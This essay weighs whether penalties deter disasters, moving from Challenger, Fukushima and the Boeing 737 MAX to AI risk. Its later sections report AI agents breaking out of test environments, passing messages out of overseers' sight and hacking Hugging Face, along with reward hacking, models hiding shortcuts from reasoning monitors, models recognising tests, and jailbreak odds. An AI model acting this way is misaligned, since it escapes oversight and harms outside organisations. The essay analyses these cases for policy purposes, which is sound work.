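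Private lawsuits have continued. In August 2026, Boeing admitted full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in open court (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*). A jury awarded one victim's family $29 million (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

A larger penalty might have changed what Boeing told the FAA. People who mislead an official know they are doing it and can weigh the chance of getting caught. Honest disclosure could have led the FAA to require that pilots learn about MCAS, which might have saved the planes. A larger penalty for crashes is much less likely to have changed the design. By January 2020, Boeing expected the grounding of the MAX to cost it more than $18 billion, about 75 times the later criminal penalty. A company that believed the design could cause two crashes would have had ample reason to add the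 second sensor without any fine.

The second crash is harder to excuse than the first. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The FAA believed a warning to pilots would be enough while Boeing worked on a fix, so it let the planes keep flying.

### Studies of many accidents

Famous disasters may not be typical, so Sonnemans, Körvers and colleagues looked for warnings before smaller accidents. *Accidents, often the result of an 'uncontrolled business process'* examines 17 accidents in the chemical and petrochemical industry. Companies often said they had taken every possible precaution and could not have foreseen their accidents, but the researchers argued that they could have done so from earlier warning signs. Körvers and Sonnemans, in *Accidents*, found a similar pattern in a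 larger set of accidents. Disruptions had recurred in daily operations beforehand, but the usual safety indicators did not pick them up.

In *Importance of indications of deviations for preventing incidents at Seveso sites*, Manuel, Spruijt and colleagues analyzed 375 incidents over 20 years at Dutch sites that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals. They asked whether there had been any sign of a problem, and whether staff had detected it, diagnosed it correctly, and responded.

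This breakdown helps in thinking about penalties. If nothing indicated a problem, the firm may have faced an unrecognized hazard, and no fine would have helped. If a gauge showed the problem and nobody looked at it, the firm was probably disorganized. If staff understood the problem and managers did nothing, the managers may have made a calculated choice. Challenger's engineers detected the damage but misdiagnosed it. TEPCO's engineers came much closer to the right diagnosis, but their company did not respond in time.

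Researchers have less often counted how many decisions involved deliberate calculation. Vaughan cites the criminologist Peter Grabosky, who studied 17 cases of misconduct by public organizations and found evidence in only two that people had carefully weighed costs and benefits. The sample is small and excludes private companies, which might calculate more. But these were all cases of misconduct, where calculation should be more common than in accidents generally.

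Even apparently clear cases of calculation can be ambiguous. In the 1970s, Ford kept making the Pinto, which had a dangerous fuel tank, after an internal memo compared the cost of a redesign with the cost of deaths, at $200,000 each. Vaughan suggests that the managers may have thought this was just good business. If so, they did not see their calculation as wrongdoing, but a large enough fine might still have changed the result because they would have counted it as a cost.

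The accident studies share the weakness of starting from accidents. Suppose 300 of 1,000 chemical plants have recurring disruptions and 10 plants have a serious accident in a given year, nine of them among the 300. A researcher studying the accidents would find that 90% of them happened at plants with disruptions. But a manager who saw the same disruptions beforehand would face only a 3% chance of an accident that year. The disruptions would still be a useful warning, because the risk at the other plants would be about 0.14%, but they would not show that an accident was about to happen.

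### Why warnings look clearer afterward

People who know how an event turned out tend to think that outcome was more likely than they would have otherwise, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by giving people descriptions of unfamiliar historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and telling only some of them a supposed outcome. Those who were told an outcome thought it had been more likely than those who were not, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they had not known it.

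Hindsight can affect legal judgments. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Only 24% of those who judged the decision in advance thought the precaution was justified. Among those who read the same evidence but learned that a flood had happened, 57% thought the city had been negligent not to take it.

Hindsight bias makes it hard to use inquiries as evidence of what people should have known. Vaughan argued that signals which looked clear to the public after Challenger had seemed weak, mixed or routine to the engineers. The booster joints were among hundreds of items on the shuttle whose failure could have destroyed it. An investigator who knows which item failed can easily find the memo that warned about it.

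Japanese judges disagreed about the 15.7-meter tsunami estimate even with all the documents in front of them. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company more than 13 trillion yen for failing to act. An appeals court reversed this in 2025, finding that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami clearly enough. The same year, the Supreme Court made final the acquittals of two former executives on charges of professional negligence. Criminal courts require stronger proof than civil courts, but that difference does not explain why the two civil courts disagreed.

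But a company can use hindsight bias as an excuse. Krausmann and Necci's *Thinking the unthinkable* criticizes calling technological accidents "Black Swans", meaning extreme events that nobody could have anticipated. It argues that such accidents are generally foreseeable and that companies can prevent them by managing risk responsibly and heeding warnings.

Evidence from before the accident is the best protection against both mistakes. Boisjoly's memo, TEPCO's calculation and the 2015 question about Boeing's sensor all came from people who did not know what would happen. It also helps to look at what other firms did with similar information, since they did not know the outcome either. The owners of the Onagawa and Tokai plants had taken more care with comparable evidence, which makes the case against TEPCO stronger than hindsight alone would.

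### How common discounted warnings are

In all three disasters, someone identified the danger and people with more authority discounted it. The hazards were mostly suspected rather than proven. NASA's managers thought the joints had enough margin, TEPCO's executives wanted more research, and Boeing's engineers counted on pilots to react quickly. Only Boeing admitted to a crime, and it concerned what employees told the FAA, not the decision to rely on one sensor.

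Three cases can't show how common this pattern is, especially since all three became famous partly because investigators found warnings. Two disasters from 2010 also seem to fit it. Inspectors had repeatedly fined the Upper Big Branch coal mine before an explosion killed 29 miners, and workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig misread a critical pressure test hours before the rig exploded. But these two disasters involved very different proportions of violation and misunderstanding, so "a discounted warning" covers a wide range of conduct.

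Some disasters come much closer to willful violation. In 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. The owner had added floors illegally. Large cracks had appeared the day before and an engineer had called the building unsafe, but factory managers ordered people back to work. A credible threat of prison might well have changed that decision, since the people responsible had been clearly warned and could simply have kept the workers out.

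Cases of nearly pure ignorance are harder to find, but the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, was one. De Havilland knew that repeated pressurization could weaken a cabin, so it put a test section through about 18,000 pressure cycles. But it had already exposed that section to a much higher pressure, which happened to make the metal more resistant to fatigue, so the test overstated how long a cabin would last. Two Comets broke up in the air in 1954 after only about 1,300 and 900 pressurized flights. The first breakup was a warning, however, and the second happened after officials had let the Comet return to service ten weeks later, before anyone knew what had caused the first.

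## Which predicted AI catastrophes involve a knowing breach

None of the catastrophes that AI researchers predict has happened yet, so there are no memos or testimony to examine, as there were after Fukushima. But for each predicted route to disaster, we can still ask whose decision would matter, whether anyone could write down the right precaution today, and whether a developer that failed to take it would have acted willfully, incompetently or in ignorance.

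The political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe sorted AI risks into misuse, accidents and structural risks in their 2019 essay *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Misuse means someone uses AI to do harm on purpose, and an accident means a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. Structural risks arise when AI changes the situation in which people make decisions, so harm can follow even if nobody misuses a system and no system malfunctions. For example, AI that was very good at locating hidden missiles could make a nuclear power fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack, and so more willing to fire them early. Structural risks are hard to address with sanctions because there may be nobody to fine.

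### Misuse by outsiders

A person who uses a model to plan a nerve gas attack knows he is breaking the law. He already risks life in prison, and a fine on the developer will not change his mind. An AI regulator can instead influence the developer's decisions about whether to release the model, who may use it, and how hard its safeguards are to get around.

A legislature could write a rule today that requires many of the right precautions, including all those covered in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report has sections on testing by outside experts, action against accounts that misuse the model, special access for trusted users, and how well the safeguards withstand "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions.

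It would have more trouble deciding how strong the safeguards must be. If a safeguard stopped 99% of jailbreak attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 300 times would still have about a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

A developer could fail to prevent weapons misuse because it willfully releases a model that its own framework requires it to hold back, or because it incompetently loses the test results. It could also fail to realize that the model helps with some obscure step in making a weapon. But developers have studied this danger for years, so they can less easily plead ignorance of it than of most others.

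Some developers publish their models' weights (the numbers learned in training), which lets anyone copy and run the models. These developers face a starker choice, because users can remove the safeguards and the developers can't take the models back.

### Theft of a model

A thief who copies the weights of an unpublished model can do the same things with it. Theft is not one of the three harms in California's definition of catastrophic risk, but it could lead to any of them.

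*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, describes 38 ways to steal a model's weights and sets out five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker. Many of the measures are standard in computer security, such as keeping few copies of the weights and giving few employees access to them. A rule could therefore list most of what a developer should do to stop ordinary criminals. Nevo and colleagues doubted that any company could yet protect its weights from the most capable governments without help from its own government.

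Model theft is probably the route to catastrophe closest to a compliance problem. Developers know that people want to steal their models, and they know roughly what better security would cost. Much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, so a developer has some reason to spend too little on security, and a fine could correct that.

The main exception is a disorganized developer, which may buy excellent security tools and still leave a former contractor's password working. A developer that knows theft is a danger could also lose its weights through a software flaw that nobody had discovered.

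### Loss of control of a misaligned model

A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* mentions two ways training can produce one. In reward hacking, a model learns to score highly without properly doing the task, for instance by altering a test that its code should have passed. In goal misgeneralization, a model learns an aim that matches the intended one during training but differs from it in new situations.

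The developer's staff decide how to train the model, how long to test it, how much freedom to give it inside the company's systems, and when to shut it down. Sanctions can influence all these decisions. A rule could also require developers to contain and monitor their models. After the break-ins of 2026, few people would call either precaution obscure.

But no rule can specify a training method that reliably gives a powerful model the intended aims, because nobody has found one. The Axios reporter Mills (2026) wrote in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that researchers had no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models. An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, described manual monitoring as the only general strategy then known for reducing reward hacking, but one that was unlikely to keep working as models' actions became more complex.

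A developer that lost control of a model would therefore probably have known that training sometimes produces misaligned models, but not that this particular model was misaligned. People who stress misunderstanding and people who stress accountability disagree mainly about whether to call that ignorance.

### Harm from many actors' combined choices

Developers can also cause a disaster together when each one's choice looks reasonable on its own. Suppose two developers could each spend three more months testing a new model. If both do, each makes $10 billion. If only one does, its rival takes most of the market and makes $14 billion, while the careful developer makes $4 billion. If neither does, each makes $8 billion.

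Each developer earns more by rushing, whatever the other one does, so both rush. Each makes $8 billion, but would have made $10 billion if both had waited. Their managers may fully understand the danger, but they have broken no rule if no law requires the tests.

This kind of race could become a compliance problem if a legislature wrote the missing rule. An expected fine of more than $4 billion for skipping the tests would make waiting the better choice for each developer, whatever the other did, and both would be better off than without the rule. Mills reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. But it is difficult to bind every serious competitor, including those in other countries, as the rule would have to do.

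Other combined harms are much harder to write rules for. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists "multi-agent risks", in which interacting AI systems collude, come into conflict or set off a chain of failures. If agents from four companies caused a financial crash by reacting to one another's trades, each company might have tested its own agent thoroughly, and nobody yet knows which extra test any of them should have run.

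### What the classifications of AI risk count

In their 2023 paper *TASRA*, the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell classify AI risks by accountability. They ask whose actions lead to a harm, whether those people act together, and whether they act deliberately. The six resulting types of risk correspond only roughly to the ways a frontier AI developer can fail.

| Critch and Russell's type | What happens | The developer's likely part in it |
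|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Many creators' systems together cause a harm for which no one creator is accountable | Often no breach by anyone |
| Bigger than expected | A system that nobody expected to matter much, such as a research prototype, has a huge effect | Uninformed or disorganized |
| Worse than expected | A system that was meant to have a large, good effect does harm instead | Mostly uninformed |
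| Willful indifference | A company knowingly allows harmful side effects for the sake of profit or influence | Knowing, and willful if a rule forbids it |
| Criminal weaponization | Criminals use AI to do harm | Depends on its safeguards and security |
| State weaponization | A government uses AI in war or to repress people | Depends on its safeguards, its security and its customers |

Of the six types in Critch and Russell's classification, only willful indifference closely describes an amoral calculator. Critch and Russell classified the possibilities without estimating how likely each one was, so the classification doesn't show what share of catastrophes would come from calculation.

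The same problem arises in the largest collection of published AI risks, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), which gathered 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications and recorded whether each was intentional. According to the newsletter essay *1,725 Ways AI Could Go Wrong*, 35% were intentional, 37% were unintentional and the rest were unclear. The shares were almost the same in an earlier version with 1,612 risks (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024, *The AI Risk Repository*).

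The repository's definition of intent has little to do with breaking rules, so its share of intentional risks, about a third, is not a measure of how much AI risk sanctions could address. It classifies a risk as intentional if the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal. A terrorist's use of a chatbot fits this definition even if the developer did everything right. A misaligned model's deception of its operators might also fit, because the repository covers harms that AI systems cause. But if a company knowingly skips a required test to save money and does not expect its model to hurt people, the repository could classify the resulting harm as unintentional, even though the violation was willful.

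The repository counts how often authors have described a kind of risk, so the shares do not measure probability either. Authors may describe a danger often because it is easy to study, in the news or simple to divide into smaller parts. A paper that lists ten kinds of offensive chatbot reply adds ten entries, while one that describes a single way for AI to start a nuclear war adds one. The shares therefore do not support the newsletter essay's inference that most of the danger is harm nobody set out to cause.

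A survey of experts shows how far counts and probabilities can diverge. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about the repository's 24 categories of risk. The experts gave estimates over three rounds in late 2025 and could revise them after seeing one another's reasons. In the survey, a catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

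Competition between developers or governments made up only 1% of the entries in the earlier version of the repository. Yet the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that it would lead to catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. Weapons and cyberattacks had five times as many entries, but the experts' estimate for them was only about a quarter higher, at 21.0%.

These estimates are opinions too, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The experts gave 18 of the 24 categories at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be at least 85%. But the categories overlap, so combining the figures would count some disasters more than once. For example, an AI system that helped make a biological weapon could fall under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

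The survey also asked about a scenario in which companies and governments adopt "pragmatic mitigations". The experts still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five categories, including dangerous capabilities and weapons. This counts against the view that most of the danger is a compliance problem, though these measures may fall well short of the best rules a legislature could write. Competition was not among the five, so the experts apparently thought these measures could considerably reduce the risk from the race between developers.

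### How well developers understand their own models

Some AI hazards have surprised experts. In 2025, researchers found that training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, could make it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* notes that experts failed to predict this result in a survey. A developer that trained a model on such data before the discovery would have faced a nearly unrecognized hazard, but published research now warns of it.

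Screening training data for harmful content does not always prevent misalignment. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data could pass a safety screen similar to those Anthropic uses for its own models and still make a small research model misaligned. The researchers were deliberately trying to beat one of several defenses, and nobody deployed the resulting models, so the experiment does not show that this happens by accident. But it does show that a developer could comply fully with a law requiring data screening and still produce a misaligned model.

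#### Google's training error

A mistake at Google shows how a reasonable-looking precaution can backfire. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text, or have another AI system read it, to catch bad behavior. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google had a penalty for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied it to a model's written reasoning. This happened in a small run that was not part of any model Google sells.

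The penalty did more to stop the model from mentioning its shortcuts than to stop it from taking them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report showing that, over the course of training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

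If the signs in the solutions tracked actual shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. The penalty probably caused this increase, because in a comparable run without the mistake, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

Google's error came more from incompetence than from ignorance. OpenAI researchers had already shown that models under this kind of pressure can learn to hide their intentions while still cheating. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, had summarized their paper and warned that the mistake was harder to avoid than it looked.

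A one-sentence rule could forbid penalizing a model for what it writes in its reasoning. Google already wanted to avoid this, so the threat of a fine would have added little motivation. Software that checked each training run for this error would probably have helped more.

#### The limits of testing

Developers rely on tests to find out whether training has gone wrong, and the tests have serious weaknesses. The second International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026, warned that models were increasingly able to tell a test from real use. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than usual or hide an ability, so developers could miss a danger before release. The report also warned that pre-release test results do not reliably predict what a model will do in the world.

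De Havilland did not know that its tests of the Comet were misleading, but AI developers know that theirs might be. Google's safety report has a section on models that recognize tests or deliberately do badly on them.

Researchers also lack good measurements of how training changes a model's character. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with contributors from OpenAI and Anthropic, presents a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It says that discussion of this question still relies mostly on qualitative arguments. If the people who train the models are only now learning to measure these pressures, a regulator can hardly set limits on them.

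There is also evidence of progress. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems look for ways to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, and the best methods reduced them significantly. But they chose problems that public tests can already measure. Their result suggests that developers can fix many failures once someone has found and measured them, but it doesn't show how many failures remain undiscovered.

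Owain Evans, who studies unexpected effects of training, drew a similar distinction in an interview with Qureshi. He considers current methods a success for today's chatbots but not nearly reliable enough for systems that will make more important decisions. In one of his studies, Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude. It did not do this for Google or OpenAI. The bias may have been unintentional, and a user who saw only one answer could not have noticed it.

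### The argument from developers' own warnings

People who want to hold developers accountable can accept all of this evidence and use it against them. If a company knows that its tests are unreliable and its training methods sometimes fail, it knows that its next model could be dangerous. The company therefore suspects that it could lose control of the model and chooses to go ahead anyway.

Much of the evidence for this argument comes from developers and their staff. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote publicly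 in September that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe".

Mills's sources were anonymous, and worried people may be more willing than their colleagues to talk to a reporter. But the public statements alone make it hard for either company to claim that nobody had thought of the danger.

Companies also make specific choices that their critics have warned about. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a news report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it reason outside the usual sequence of steps. If a model does less of its reasoning in writing, monitors have less to read. A company that adopts such a technique might judge that the benefits outweigh this drawback, but it can't claim that it never considered it.

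The criminal-law term for this state of mind is recklessness. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal statutes, a person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. He does not have to want the harm or be sure that it will happen. A developer could argue that the risk was justifiable because its models might help cure diseases, or because less careful rivals would take its place if it stopped.

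The main reply to the argument is that a firm can know a danger exists without knowing which precaution works. Some of the insiders Mills describes think researchers can solve the control problem, while others think the companies should stop training new models, yet all of them may be equally aware of the danger.

Doubt about a remedy can weaken a penalty's effect just as much as doubt about a hazard. In the earlier example, a developer has $300 billion to lose and could buy a $200 million safeguard that might cut the chance of catastrophe from 3% to 2%. If the developer is certain that the hazard is real but gives the safeguard only a 5% chance of working, it values the safeguard at $150 million, the same as the developer that doubted the hazard. That is less than the safeguard costs, so it is not worth buying.

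However, this reply leaves out one precaution that every developer understands, which is not releasing the model. Suppose that the same developer expects $10 billion in profit from the release, that no safeguard works, and that holding the model back would remove the 3% chance of catastrophe. The developer puts its own expected loss from the release at $9 billion, so it releases the model, even though the public stands to lose far more. An expected fine of just over $1 billion for the release would change the developer's decision, even though its engineers would still not know how to make the model safe.

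Holding back a release would not remove all of the danger, since a model can also do harm while only its developer is using it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A rule might therefore have to restrict training and internal use as well.

A ban would also have to specify which models are too dangerous, based on tests that sometimes give misleading results. Stopping also has drawbacks. A ban on surgery in 1800 would have prevented surgical infections, but patients whom surgeons could have saved would have died.

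A ban on unreasonably risky models does not have to wait for anyone to solve alignment. New York dropped such a ban from the RAISE Act. Without one, a developer can knowingly release a model its own staff consider unsafe, and the release does not in itself breach the main duties in New York or California.

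## What the AI incidents and alleged breaches of 2026 show

Three episodes in 2026 left enough of a record to try sorting frontier developers by type. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its safety framework required. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its records and eventually found four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. None of these was a catastrophe under California's definition, but in each case there is some evidence of what people at the company knew and decided.

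### What OpenAI's staff knew before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the attack on 26 August. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune (2026).

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards because the test can't measure the hacking ability of a model that refuses to hack. Since May, agents in the company's research environment had also been leaving messages for one another on an internal server, which nobody at OpenAI had intended. OpenAI's report shows that staff had several chances to notice the problem.

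| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. | The news apparently did not reach the leaders in charge of incident response, who were still unaware of the message board in early July. |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found agents using the message board. | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. |
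| 5–7 July | After the server crashed, responders found signs of a break-in at administrator level. | They took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led responders to evidence that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. | OpenAI stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and announced the incident. |

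Most of this looks like disorganization. Two groups of employees had seen the message board by the end of June, but the people who could have connected their observations did not know the board existed. Barry Turner found the same pattern in British accident reports.

Some press accounts oversimplified the record. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, wrote that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. But the May activity OpenAI describes happened largely in training runs, and the advice to let ExploitGym continue came a month later. OpenAI's account does not show that anyone who saw the agents in May took part in the June decision. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote more precisely that the company "missed and failed to act on" warning signs. The leaders missed the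 signs in May, and the on-call staff saw some of them in June but did not act.

The decision to restart testing on 7 July is the hardest to excuse. By then, OpenAI's responders knew that agents could take over a server inside the research environment. They fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed testing two days after discovering the break-in, and agents reached the internet again the next day. The responders did not know that agents had been sharing what they learned, so they underestimated how quickly the agents would find another way out. Officials made a similar mistake when they returned the Comet airliner to service, though OpenAI's responders knew at least one cause of the failure.

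OpenAI was also already running software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but mostly on agents that write code for its own staff, not on research tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

METR and Redwood's investigation showed how much activity had gone unnoticed. According to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. They found the limits of the outside investigation even more alarming than its findings.

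#### The reported warning to executives

The strongest evidence of calculation comes from a New York Times report of 29 September, quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). Months before the attack, two employees reportedly emailed top executives, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the Times, which had seen messages in the exchange, executives replied that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said the company added no security measures.

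Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, compared this to the Ford Pinto scandal. The comparison goes beyond the published evidence. Ford's memo put a dollar value on deaths. The reported emails show that executives chose speed over extra monitoring, but not how likely they thought an attack was. They may have considered it almost impossible. But two employees had given them a reason to check, so if the Times is right, the executives chose not to investigate what was at least a suspected hazard.

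A later dispute reveals less about the managers' motives. In October, OpenAI dismissed safety staff who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that three of them had published a letter responding to allegations about the firings. OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. The dismissals can't show what managers were thinking in the spring, although inspectors often treat a firm's behavior toward its safety staff as a clue to its motives.

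### What OpenAI's training had rewarded

After the attack, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that it had sometimes rewarded the models for behavior like this. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original and copied it. The automatic grader gave the agent a good score, which made similar behavior more likely.

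OpenAI also found that models had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the tools they expected didn't work. This behavior became more common over part of a training run for the model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI did not intend to set impossible tasks, but some tasks in very large training runs are broken, and a model that gets around the obstacle can earn a reward.

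The test itself had the same flaw. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and its creators say some may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them might have kept many agents from looking for another way to get the answers.

OpenAI had studied reward hacking for about a decade, but it did not know in advance that its training had encouraged this particular behavior. It says that it fixes most of the reward hacks it sees, but that they are hard to separate from legitimate shortcuts, which an intelligent agent should sometimes find. So OpenAI already suspected the general hazard. Finding the pattern required no new science. OpenAI found it within weeks once it searched its records for the right things, although it says hindsight helped it recognize the behavior.

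### California's lawsuit and OpenAI's reply

California sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco. California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack foreseeable and blames an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes a newsletter in which he wrote that the company "disregarded red flags".

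According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that agents attacked or got into other systems without permission, including databases of widely used code and foreign governments' health databases.

The significance of the 80 losses of control depends on when OpenAI learned about them. If managers knew about dozens of them before July, they could hardly say that the attack on Hugging Face was a surprise. If OpenAI found most of them in the searches it ran after the attack, the losses of control are better evidence that its monitoring was weak than that it knowingly took a risk.

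The state and OpenAI also give different accounts of how the company discovered the attack. The state says in its complaint that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI says in its technical report that its own security tool raised the alert on 19 July and that the company then contacted Hugging Face. In either account, Hugging Face had publicly announced the break-in before OpenAI realized its own agents were responsible.

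How foreseeable the attack was depends partly on the date. In early May, OpenAI knew that models sometimes cheat and that no test environment is perfect, as did every frontier developer. By 27 June, its responders knew that agents were using an internal server in ways nobody had intended. By 7 July, they knew of an administrator-level break-in on that server. The case that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack is therefore much stronger for its decision to restart the tests than for its original design of the test environment.

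#### The laws the complaint invokes

The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a law that lets the state sue over a public nuisance, rather than SB 53. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) describes the Unfair Competition Law as a law against unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Bonta wants civil penalties. He also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

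The state can use the Unfair Competition Law to sue over a breach of another statute, so it could in principle bring SB 53 into the case that way. But neither Lecher nor Boone mentions such a claim.

SB 53 seems poorly suited to the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the law, according to Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar incidents disclosed by Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either. OpenAI has since asked California to require developers to monitor their models for attacks on other organizations' confidential information.

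KQED reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law's text excludes only deception that a test was designed to provoke. OpenAI designed ExploitGym to provoke hacking, so a lawyer could argue that agents' deception of the company still counts under the law. The state would then have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which would be hard because the agents were trying to cheat on a test.

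SB 53 might also apply because the complaint alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. Breaking a policy could violate the law even though nobody was hurt, but only if that policy is part of the safety framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish.

Any penalty OpenAI faced under the Unfair Competition Law could be small. The law has long capped civil penalties at $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be only $200,000. But courts have some freedom in how they count, and a court that counted each customer who saw a misleading safety claim could reach a much larger figure. A court order that changed how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the penalty.

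#### Whether an industry-wide problem is a defense

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

His first point helps OpenAI because other developers also failed to contain or watch their models, which makes it harder to say that OpenAI was unusually careless. It also hurts OpenAI, because the company can't claim not to have known about a hazard that every major lab has identified. Comparison with better-prepared firms counted against TEPCO, but if no frontier developer had prepared well, comparing OpenAI with the others can't show what a careful company would have done.

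The whole industry might have been careless. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. American courts have long held that following an industry's custom does not prove a company took reasonable care, since everyone in the industry may have been saving money in the same way.

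Bonta says OpenAI "knowingly tested a dangerous product". OpenAI did know that the models were good at hacking, because it wanted to measure that ability. It also switched off safeguards on purpose, but a developer that never does this may underestimate what its model can do after someone steals or tricks it. It matters more whether OpenAI's containment was strong enough to replace the safeguards it had removed, and OpenAI concedes in its own report that some controls needed to be stronger.

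### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic began looking for similar incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It found three incidents the next day. On 27 July it told the affected organizations it could reach, and on 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The two victims Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins.

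All three incidents happened in test environments built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew. In the most serious incident, a model obtained several hundred rows of real data from a company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target.

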